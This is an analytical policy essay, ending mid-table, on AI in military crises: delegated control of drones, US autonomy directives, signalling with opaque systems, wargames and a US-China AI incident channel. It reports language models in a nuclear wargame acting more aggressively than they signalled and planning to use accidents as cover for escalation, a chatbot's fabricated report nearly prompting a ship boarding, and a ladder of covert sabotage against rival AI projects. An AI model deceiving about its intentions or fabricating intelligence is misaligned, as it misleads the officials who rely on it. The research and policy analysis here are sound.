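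Hill and Gerras also cite reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. A second officer said he spent 20 seconds on each and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could review 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

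American forces now use similar tools. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for finding targets, began with machine learning that picked out objects in drone footage. ARI, relying on press reports from February and March 2026, says that Anthropic's language model Claude supported the raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and was used inside Maven to support the war in Iran. AI reportedly helped produce targets in Iran faster than people could have alone.

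ARI also reports targeting errors in Iran, but it does not show that AI caused them or report how often officers rejected a recommendation. The rejection rate would be useful, though a low rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them.

### What Bouchard found at sea

Long before AI, leaders could not direct every military encounter. In *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Bouchard (1988) examined how American leaders controlled their ships in four crises: the Taiwan Strait in 1958, Cuba in 1962, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. He also studied four peacetime attacks on American ships, including the one on the *Maddox*.

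In Joseph Bouchard's theory of stratified interaction, the two sides in a crisis exchange moves on three levels at once. National leaders deal with each other at the political level, major military commands at the strategic level, and ships and aircraft on the spot at the tactical level. Bouchard thought that writers on crisis management wrongly treated all this as a single exchange between two governments. The levels separate when leaders delegate decisions, the opposing forces watch and react to each other closely, and the crisis is acute.

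Separation is harmless as long as commanders do what their leaders would have wanted. Bouchard calls the levels decoupled when commanders make decisions that their leaders would not have made. Failed or overly slow communications created a risk of decoupling in all eight cases, and fast-moving events did so in five. Other causes include overloaded leaders and ambiguous orders, such as those that gave MacArthur discretion in Korea. Deliberate disobedience was extremely rare.

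To keep the levels together, leaders rely on what Bouchard calls mechanisms of indirect control, which are instructions that commanders receive before they need them:

- The alert system sets how ready forces must be.
- Standing orders cover routine procedures.
- Mission orders state the aim of an operation and which decisions the commander may take.
- Contingency plans let a leader start a prepared operation with one short order.
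- Rules of engagement specify when forces may use their weapons.

Leaders can combine these with direct control. In its tightest form, subordinates act only on orders. In a looser form, called control by negation, a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. Engineers now call the equivalent arrangement for machines "human on the loop". Bouchard saw that under control by negation, a leader who fails to veto an action may tacitly approve it without understanding what it involves.

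He sorted the possible results into six patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | In the eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unified interaction | Leaders directly control the forces on the spot | Never |
| Parallel stratified interaction | Commanders make their own decisions, in line with leaders' aims | Most common |
| Momentary decoupling | Leaders lose control briefly and soon regain it | Occurred |
| Decoupling, then disengagement | Forces clash outside leaders' control and break off by themselves | Occurred |
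| Inadvertent tactical escalation | A local clash grows | Never |
| Inadvertent strategic escalation | A local clash spreads to a whole region or beyond | Never |

The first row is a problem for George because Bouchard found no example of unified interaction, though he agreed it would be best for crisis management. Even in 1962, Kennedy ordered the navy to board the *Marucla* without controlling how it did so, and he directed none of the operations against Soviet submarines. Bouchard thought that leaders who try to direct everything become overloaded and focus on a few details, which may not be the dangerous ones.

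The last two rows are more reassuring. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the *Maddox* fired first, under a rule that allowed self-defence against an imminent attack. The torpedo boats broke off after about twenty minutes, American aircraft attacked them, and the fleet commander then halted the action. Bouchard found that naval clashes tend to lose momentum in this way because ships need to regroup, and because commanders dislike unpredictable fights and soon reach the limit of what they may do without permission. He concluded that the greater danger of war probably came from national leaders' decisions.

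The evidence for this is limited. Bouchard studied one navy, and none of his four crises escalated to war, so he had to infer how the two escalation patterns would work. He also concluded that differences between leaders' and commanders' views of the threat caused no problems in the missile crisis, because he wrote before historians learned about the submarine B-59. The clash involving B-59 ended in disengagement, as the theory would predict, but only because of Arkhipov.

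### Are rules in software the same kind of control?

A firing rule in a drone's software is indirect control in Bouchard's sense, because people write it beforehand for situations they will not be there to judge. In some respects it is better than an order to a ship's captain. The drone does not get tired or frightened, and engineers can test the rule in thousands of simulated encounters before anyone relies on it. If communications work, leaders can also change the rule for a whole fleet at once.

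But Bouchard did not think that written instructions were enough. He thought they worked because officers had discipline, experience and a sense of what their leaders were trying to achieve. He considered knowing when to disregard an inappropriate order the ultimate test of professional judgement. He distinguished malicious disobedience from constructive disobedience, in which a commander departs from his orders to serve their purpose and tells his superiors as soon as possible. The commander on Okinawa who questioned an apparent launch order in 1962 showed similar judgement. With a fixed rule, there is no such judgement to fall back on, so the people who write it must foresee the exceptions.

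Some of the restraints Bouchard found at sea are easy to put into software. A programmer can copy the limit on a commander's authority by requiring new permission after each engagement. Self-preservation is harder to copy, and governments may not want to, since they buy drones partly to send them where they would not send a crew. Officers also rely on unwritten understandings. In 1973, Soviet ships practised attacks on the American Sixth Fleet while American forces were on heightened alert, and American commanders held their fire because they knew or presumed it was an exercise. A program would hold fire only if someone had planned for that case.

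Machine learning also makes weapons harder to control. Older systems such as Patriot follow explicit if-then instructions, so engineers can at least trace a mistake afterwards. A newer weapon may combine an explicit rule with a learned ability to recognise objects. A rule to fire only at armed boats gives leaders little control if the recognition software mistakes fishing gear for a gun. ARI reports that Maven, trained at first on images from the Middle East, was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An adversary can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

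AI also changes the scale of an error, because ten drones with the same software will probably all make the same mistake. Human captains given a bad order may read it differently, and one of them may ask what it means.

### A drone patrol meets a rescue boat

Suppose two states are in a crisis over a strait, and one of them sends six armed, uncrewed boats to patrol it. Its defence minister approves a rule that allows a boat to fire at any vessel that comes within one kilometre at more than 30 knots after ignoring two radio warnings. This is a cautious version of the self-defence rule that the *Maddox* used.

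A ferry then catches fire, and the other state's coastguard sends a rescue boat through the patrol area at 35 knots, about 18 metres a second. A drone detects the boat three kilometres away, about 110 seconds before it will reach the one-kilometre line. An operator with a camera picture could easily recognise a rescue boat in that time. But the navy has started jamming radio signals in the strait to confuse enemy drones, so the rescue crew cannot hear the warnings and the operator has lost the link to the drone. The drone fires, as the rule allows.

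Bouchard calls this an unanticipated authorised action, in which a commander, or here a machine, stays within its instructions but does something that leaders never expected. The minister knew the rule and had approved it. He did not understand that jamming would make silence useless as a sign of hostility, because a different office had ordered the jamming. Nobody could stop the drone once the link was gone.

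A captain with the same orders might have seen the boat's markings and held fire, or he might have fired because he would have had under two minutes to decide and his crew's lives would have been at risk. The drone had no crew to protect, so the minister could have set stricter limits on its use of force than on a captain's, for instance by having it retreat without firing if it lost its link.

That default would let the other side clear the strait by jamming communications there. A government might accept that risk in a crisis, when a mistaken killing could start a war, but refuse it once war had begun. This is a political choice about how much risk to run for the objective. In software, it may be a single setting for lost communications, which an engineer could choose without anyone asking the minister.

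### American policy in late 2026

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This version, the latest full revision made public, replaced one from 2012. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that leaves much room for interpretation.

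According to an article in Lawfare, the directive only determines which types of weapon need an extra formal review before development and bans none, though many people believe it bans autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one category, depending on their operating mode.

A larger gap concerns the software used before a weapon is fired. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat AI that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong, because if software produces the target list and an officer spends 20 seconds on each name, a person has formally selected every target, and the missile that follows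 may count as semi-autonomous.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defence to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the existing definitions over starting afresh. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

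The Pentagon has decided to buy and use many more such systems. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants AI adoption at "wartime speed", announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command, though the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not arrive. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers. It does not specify who will write the rules for when these forces can fire, or who will be able to suspend those rules.

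### Is human control an illusion at this pace?

Hill and Gerras think people will lose control of military decisions made with AI, at least in high-intensity war. They expect sensors and drones to require decisions faster than people can make them. They predict that officers will fall behind and improvise, because giving up is alien to military culture. Officers will bundle decisions, defer to the machine, and change its settings without permission, for instance to let it handle more cases automatically. The chain of command will still believe that people are in control. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI with authority to kill is probably inevitable, and that a system designed to weigh risks to people might make more humane decisions than an officer who merely approves its advice.

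Their account of how people behave under a backlog is convincing. The changed settings are especially worrying for political control, because drones may follow a different rule from the one a minister approved. But their main example is weak, because the two officers who discussed Lavender said nothing to suggest that each target would vanish after 20 seconds. The pressure seems to have come from the length of the list, and commanders could have shortened it or assigned more reviewers. The argument also applies less to a crisis than to a war. Kennedy wanted very few shots fired, and a government with that aim has time to examine each one unless it is already under attack.

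ARI accepts that supervision often becomes a formality, but it wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon could kill. Operational commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI also wants developers to document how a system fails and where it should not be used, before the Pentagon awards a contract.

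The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people understand very little, and extra time helps until about seven. ARI admits that five seconds does not guarantee meaningful judgement. It also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as with Patriot, the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless. A five-second window is therefore hard to defend as protection for judgement. It makes more sense as a way to shift the burden of proof, because anyone who wanted to remove the human would have to ask for an exception.

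In the strait, such a law would have stopped the drone from firing, because jamming had cut it off from anyone who could use the five seconds. A waiver or a broad reading of the exemption for defence would have allowed it to fire. The law's effect would depend mostly on how often commanders used these exceptions.

Those who favour faster adoption stress the harm that delay and lost communications can do. A former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because jamming can disable drones that need a remote pilot. AI can also sort far more intelligence than analysts can, and autonomous machines can keep soldiers out of danger. CNAS wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control, and blames the delays on slow procurement and military culture rather than ethical rules.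 It sees reliable weapons as a military advantage, so it thinks testing has to catch up with adoption. The Pentagon has gone further in its dispute with Anthropic, resisting the supplier's limits on how its AI can be used.

Speed can help leaders manage a crisis. If software sorts the photographs in minutes instead of hours, they have more time to decide. Better analysis might also have corrected the bad estimate of when the missiles in Cuba would be ready. But leaders keep the extra time only if nobody uses it to strike sooner, and a rival with the same tools may leave them little choice but to strike. CNAS itself expects that people will be unable to supervise everything AI does and will have to trust it, which concedes much of Hill and Gerras's argument.

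Much of the disagreement depends on how often people catch a system's mistakes at a given pace. Armed forces could test this in exercises by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and varying the length of the list and the time allowed. If officers caught nine in ten mistakes with five minutes per recommendation, but one in ten with 20 seconds, a minister would know how far to rely on their approval at each speed and could decide how many targets a day to authorise.

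## Can states send clear signals when AI systems are opaque?

A leader who controls his own forces still has to make the other side understand what those forces are doing. The practice depth charges of 1962 were a mild, authorised signal, but the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 took them for an attack. An AI system is opaque when outsiders, and sometimes even its developer, cannot reliably tell why it acts as it does or what it will do next. Signals can go wrong in more ways when such systems direct the forces or sort the reports about them.

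### The five steps of a signal

For a signal to work, one side must decide what to convey and do something that conveys it. The other side must notice the action, understand it, and take its meaning into account when responding.

| Step | The blockade of 1962 | How an opaque system can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Kennedy wanted the missiles out without a war | Leaders adopt a move that software recommended, without knowing what it will convey |
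| Action | The navy stopped a few carefully chosen ships | An automated vessel does more than its government meant, or less |
| Detection | Moscow knew where the American ships were | Software built to find threats filters out a gesture of restraint |
| Interpretation | Khrushchev could see that Kennedy was determined but avoiding a clash | The other side takes a machine's error for a leader's decision |
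| Response | Soviet ships with military cargoes turned back | Automated forces react before anyone has understood the signal |

The drone that fired on a rescue boat in the imaginary strait broke the second step and would probably break the fourth. The other government would see an armed vessel attack rescuers and look for the decision behind the attack, as many members of ExCom did when a Soviet battery shot down the U-2 over Cuba.

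A state can fail to detect a rival's restraint even if every machine works as designed. Suppose a government tries to calm a crisis by sending six of its 20 missile launchers back to their garages. The rival's software ranks launchers by threat, so it may drop those six and show leaders a list of 14 dangerous launchers, with no sign of the gesture. Or it may mark the six as missing, and a nervous officer may conclude that they are hiding before an attack. Restraint is harder to detect than aggression because much of it consists of not acting. The sender can help by announcing the withdrawal, so that the rival's analysts know what to look for.

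In the spring of 2026, the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found that AI had generated at least some of the report. The account relies on unnamed sources.

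Boarding a Chinese ship would have been the kind of direct affront that Kennedy avoided by choosing to board the *Marucla*, and China's leaders would have had to work out what Washington meant by it. They might well have disbelieved the true explanation, that a chatbot had made something up.

### How errors weaken a signal

An action reveals little about a government's intentions if it often happens by accident. Suppose a patrol ship crosses a line that two rivals have agreed to respect. Beforehand, one side thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the other wanted a confrontation. If the other side does want one, its ship crosses with a probability of 0.8. If it does not, a ship with a competent crew crosses by mistake with a probability of 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the crossing was hostile:

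(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80 per cent

Now suppose the ship steers itself and has a 0.4 probability of crossing by mistake. The second term in the denominator rises from 0.04 to 0.32, and the chance of hostility falls to 33 per cent.

An observer who knows how unreliable the ship is should therefore stay fairly calm. The danger is that an observer who thinks it has a competent crew will be 80 per cent sure an incursion was deliberate, when the probability is only 33 per cent. Governments could reduce this risk by marking automated vessels and disclosing how often they stray. But a government that can blame software for every incursion can also test its rival's defences with little risk, and navies don't like to publish the faults of their equipment.

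Unreliable machines weaken deliberate warnings too. A government that sends an automated ship across the line to show it is serious will convince fewer people, because they may think the ship malfunctioned. It would have to add something a machine is unlikely to do by accident, such as a public statement by the president. George's advice to couple military moves with diplomacy therefore matters more when forces are automated.

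### Wargames with human players

Before today's language models existed, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players used crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. Some players changed these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The logic is that a threat is more believable when nobody has to make a final decision to carry it out. But the other side can't see a software setting, so it has to take the sender's word for it.

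The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. They called the work exploratory. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

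CSIS, the think tank behind *Defining Autonomy*, ran a more controlled test in early 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green, an imaginary nuclear power, in a crisis with another nuclear power, Purple, over a small state allied to Green. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups. The only difference was that one group received intelligence reports describing Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some.

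The crisis had three rounds. In the first, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in the allied state. In the third, it struck targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars. The researchers had scripted Purple's moves so that it always escalated.

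Knowing about Purple's AI had no statistically significant effect on the mix of measures players chose in the first round or on the overall severity of those measures. It also had no significant effect on which parts of Purple's military network they later wanted to attack or on how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and reach the other side's human leaders.

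But the two groups signalled differently. Informed players chose the mildest measures ten times in the first round, and uninformed players four times. Moderate measures made up 36 per cent of the informed group's choices and 60 per cent of the uninformed group's. The informed players thought Purple's AI would pick up a weak signal, while the others used stronger ones to test what Purple could do and how determined it was. In the third round, the uninformed players also chose significantly more forceful conventional attacks. They argued that escalating would end the crisis sooner, and CSIS suggests they were compensating for what they did not know.

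This last result is plausible, but it is the one significant difference among about six comparisons. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. The sample was also too small to rule out effects in the other comparisons. Neither group faced a rival without AI, so the exercises cannot support the broader conclusion that AI does not make crises more dangerous, and the researchers recommend adding such a group. Purple also followed a script, so no signal from Green could have changed its actions, however clear the signal was.

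In the discussions, players wanted more surveillance of Purple to get early warning, but realised that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake the extra aircraft for preparations to attack. Some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information, so its advice would get worse just when Green needed Purple to understand a signal. By the third round, the informed players thought they were signalling to the other side's algorithms as well as its leaders.

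Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found a different effect of uncertainty in a much larger set of games about cyber weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), which she wrote with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on 580 players. Players who feared that their nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though a secondary effect of this fear was that they became more willing to delegate or automate the decision to launch. The greater danger came from players who had a way into the rival's system, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively.

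Uncertainty seems to have made CSIS's players more forceful, while in Schneider's games confidence was more dangerous than doubt. Both results can be true, because CSIS's players were unsure about a rival's capabilities and responded with conventional weapons, whereas Schneider's were unsure about their own defences and were considering nuclear ones. But together they make it hard to say whether a government that reveals more about how its AI works will calm a rival or tempt it to attack, perhaps by showing it how to disable the system.

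### Nuclear crises between language models

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), which Schneider wrote with Max Lamparth and others, compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating the same teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. George thought it essential to know how a particular foreign leader will read a signal, and a model that cannot reproduce the difference between a pacifist and an aggressive sociopath is a poor guide to that.

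In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, with no human players. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal stating its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

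Signals and actions matched about 70 per cent of the time overall, but Claude's record shows why this average is a poor guide in a crisis. When Claude chose an action scoring below 200, the action matched its signal in 84 per cent of cases. In the middle range, from 200 to 500, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had records of its earlier moves but did not adjust. A government that judged such a system by its conduct in quiet times would trust its signals too much in a crisis.

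Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the software replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one, and only that model was told. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents, for instance as cover for a deliberate escalation later. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a less severe choice to the maximum. In one of these games, it had described its choice as a limited strike on military targets.

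Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. The median of its highest score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. George had thought an ultimatum helped end the missile crisis, so this result would be an important warning if it applied to real advisers. But Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

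These results look very different from CSIS's, where experienced people kept searching for a diplomatic way out. This is partly because the researchers asked different questions. CSIS studied how people respond to a rival that uses AI, RAND's game included machines that acted faster than their commanders, and Payne studied what language models do when they play the commanders. A real crisis could combine all three, with cautious leaders, machines that act too quickly and an AI adviser that recommends aggressive moves.

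The models' play is weak evidence of what a government using them would do. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so players could not aim for a compromise acceptable to both sides. The models also faced no real consequences. Their training data include much Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, which Payne offers as one possible reason for their choices. A government would be more likely to have a model summarise reports or suggest options to officials, with different instructions, and would probably use a newer model than these three. The sample is also small, at 21 games, because turns within a game are not independent.

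In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested also tended to escalate, although peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones (cited in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). This makes it less likely that Payne's result is a quirk of his design, but it doesn't show whether models would behave the same way when advising a real government. An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games if they are to "move beyond anecdote". The comparison with 214 experts is a step in that direction. A defence ministry could go further by giving its own model the instructions and data it would have in a crisis, and comparing it with the officials it is supposed to advise. The test could include withdrawals and other conciliatory moves, and the ministry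 could count how many the model leaves out of its summaries.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In a crisis over AI itself, governments would also need to signal what they will tolerate. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to disable the leading project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, each should be deterred from racing ahead.

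They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their ladder of measures runs roughly as follows:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival's project can do.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by insiders or hackers who quietly degrade the training of a model.
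3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The ladder offers graduated options, and its lower rungs do well on some of George's criteria. Covert sabotage kills nobody and does not look like the start of a general war. It also leaves the victim a face-saving exit, because a government can abandon a failing project without admitting that anyone forced it to.

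However, covert sabotage is nearly useless as a signal. The proposal notes that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps an attacker hide. The victim may then blame its own engineers, repair the damage and carry on. The Stuxnet malware, for example, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before security researchers exposed it in 2010. While it stayed hidden, it could delay the Iranian programme but could not persuade Iran's leaders to change course. A government that wants its rival to recognise a demand has to add a private message or escalate to an open attack.

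An open attack raises the opposite problem, because the victim may think it means more than it does. A data centre that trains a new model may also serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces. If its power fails during a crisis, officials cannot easily tell whether a rival is trying to stop one project or to blind them before a war. They may also blame a rival for an accident. A government expecting sabotage could mistake an accidental intrusion like the one at Hugging Face for the start of a foreign attack.

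Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate this objection. They reply that AI powers should clarify the escalation ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps towards a launch. The aim is for each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage a threatening project, and not to mistake such an attack for something else. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they can avoid bombing, and to build large data centres far from cities. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

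The reply is reasonable for an open attack on an isolated site that only trains models. It is much weaker for covert measures, which depend on the victim not knowing. It also assumes that rivals can agree on what a threatening project looks like, and recognizing one would be harder for inspectors than counting missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will be able to do, and methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

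Without such a test, a government that gives in to the threat has trouble proving it. Khrushchev could show that his missiles were leaving because American aircraft could photograph them on the decks of ships. A laboratory that halts a training run can resume it on other computers, and its rival may suspect that it has. The threat then continues after the government has complied, which removes much of the reason to comply. The proposal may therefore first be useful for what it says about inspections, which would let a government signal restraint as well as detect danger.

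### A channel between Washington and Beijing

A direct explanation can correct the impression left by a misleading action if it arrives in time and the other side believes it. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on exports of AI chips, which have long divided the two governments. Keeping chips out of the proposal follows the principle of limited objectives, because a dispute about them could otherwise hold up an agreement about incidents.

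On 25 September the White House announced that President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, who met in Washington that week, had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* would have its next round by November. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account. Xi's remarks were more general and stressed that AI must develop under human control.

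Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But more than six weeks after the agreement, he gave no start date and no details of how the alerts would work, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out.

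The two presidents met again in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. On 19 November Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The channel could still work despite this disagreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little when they set up their hotline in 1963. But a hotline needs working arrangements, and the public statements about this one do not specify three of them.

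One question is what would trigger an alert. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's "superintelligence" models, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. A model that escapes from a laboratory would presumably count. The false report about the Chinese ship might not, because no model escaped and the error lay in how officials used a chatbot's answer. A clash between two navies' drones might not count either. TechSpot reports that American and Chinese security experts have called for a separate military hotline, so that neither side mistakes accidental or unauthorised AI activity for a deliberate attack. Neither government had publicly endorsed the idea when TechSpot published its report in September.

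In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a broader channel modelled on the Cold War hotline, but her plan is not law. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that the channel would cover major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system and other serious incidents that threatened either country's security.

The governments also have to decide who will operate the channel. The treasury secretary negotiated it in public, but a treasury does not command ships or investigate cyberattacks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch when the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Each end of the channel needs both kinds of people, because in an emergency an engineer who receives an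 alert may understand it but lack the authority to hold back a retaliatory strike, while a diplomat may have access to the leaders but not know what to ask.

The last gap is response time. An alert within six hours could be useful during a cyberattack that takes fifteen hours, but a clash between automated weapons might be over in six minutes. The duty officers would also have to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a direct line. Regular test messages would at least show whether somebody was there, and a missed reply to a test is much easier to investigate than one during a crisis.

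Even a prompt alert may not persuade the recipient. Suppose China suffers a cyberattack and thinks it equally likely that the United States attacked deliberately or lost control of a model. Washington would report a loss of control with probability 0.9 if that had happened, and might make the same claim with probability 0.6 if it had attacked deliberately. By the earlier formula, hearing the claim lowers China's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 40 per cent. A false claim would be harder to make if Washington also had to supply records that Chinese experts could check. If this reduced the probability of a false claim after a deliberate attack to 0.1, China's estimate would drop to 10 per cent.

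Such records could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses it exploited. A government can reveal less and still be believed if it sends the alert before the victim notices anything, since a deliberate attacker would rarely give away the attack. A warning like this would also have spared the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise their worst dilemma, whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. But a government can only report what it knows. Hugging Face's intruder went unidentified for about a week, and if the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to send for most of that time.

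## How do the principles apply when the other side is a company?

A few private firms own the most advanced AI systems, so in many AI emergencies a government will have to deal with a company, whether or not a rival state is involved. For example, the US government can warn China about a runaway American model only if the company that built it has told the US government. A government may want the company to stop a project, hand over information or keep supplying a service, and the company may have good reasons to refuse.

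Two American cases from 2026 show how far George's principles apply to companies. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its AI, then tried to cut the company off. Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and told the government, which reportedly asked them to pause the research. Both cases involved demands, pressure and attempts to agree on terms, though neither was an acute emergency.

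### What makes a company different

George worried about hurting an opponent so badly that it had to retaliate. A company has no army, so a government that pushes too hard mainly risks losing the company's help. The engineers who trained a model usually know more than any official about how it behaves, and nobody can replace them during an emergency. A firm that expects punishment may let its lawyers answer every question, or keep quiet about the next problem.

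The law binds both sides, so officials can take a company to court, and a company can sue the government and win. A company can therefore back down in a way Khrushchev could not, by obeying a judge without conceding that the officials were right.

A company also answers to its owners and customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two firms preparing to go public. They had to persuade investors that they were growing fast, and governments that their models were not too dangerous. An official who asks a firm to withdraw a model for a month may consider this a modest precaution, while the firm expects to lose customers to a rival.

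A firm can also be a government's partner and opponent at the same time. In April 2026 the Pentagon was defending in court its claim that Anthropic was a risk to national security. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model around that time.

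### From a private request to seizure

A government's graduated options against a company range from a telephone call to a takeover. The American government already has some of these powers, while others are untested or only proposed.

| Measure | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private request | Needs no legal power, and the firm may refuse |
| Public warning to users | Agencies can issue one at any time |
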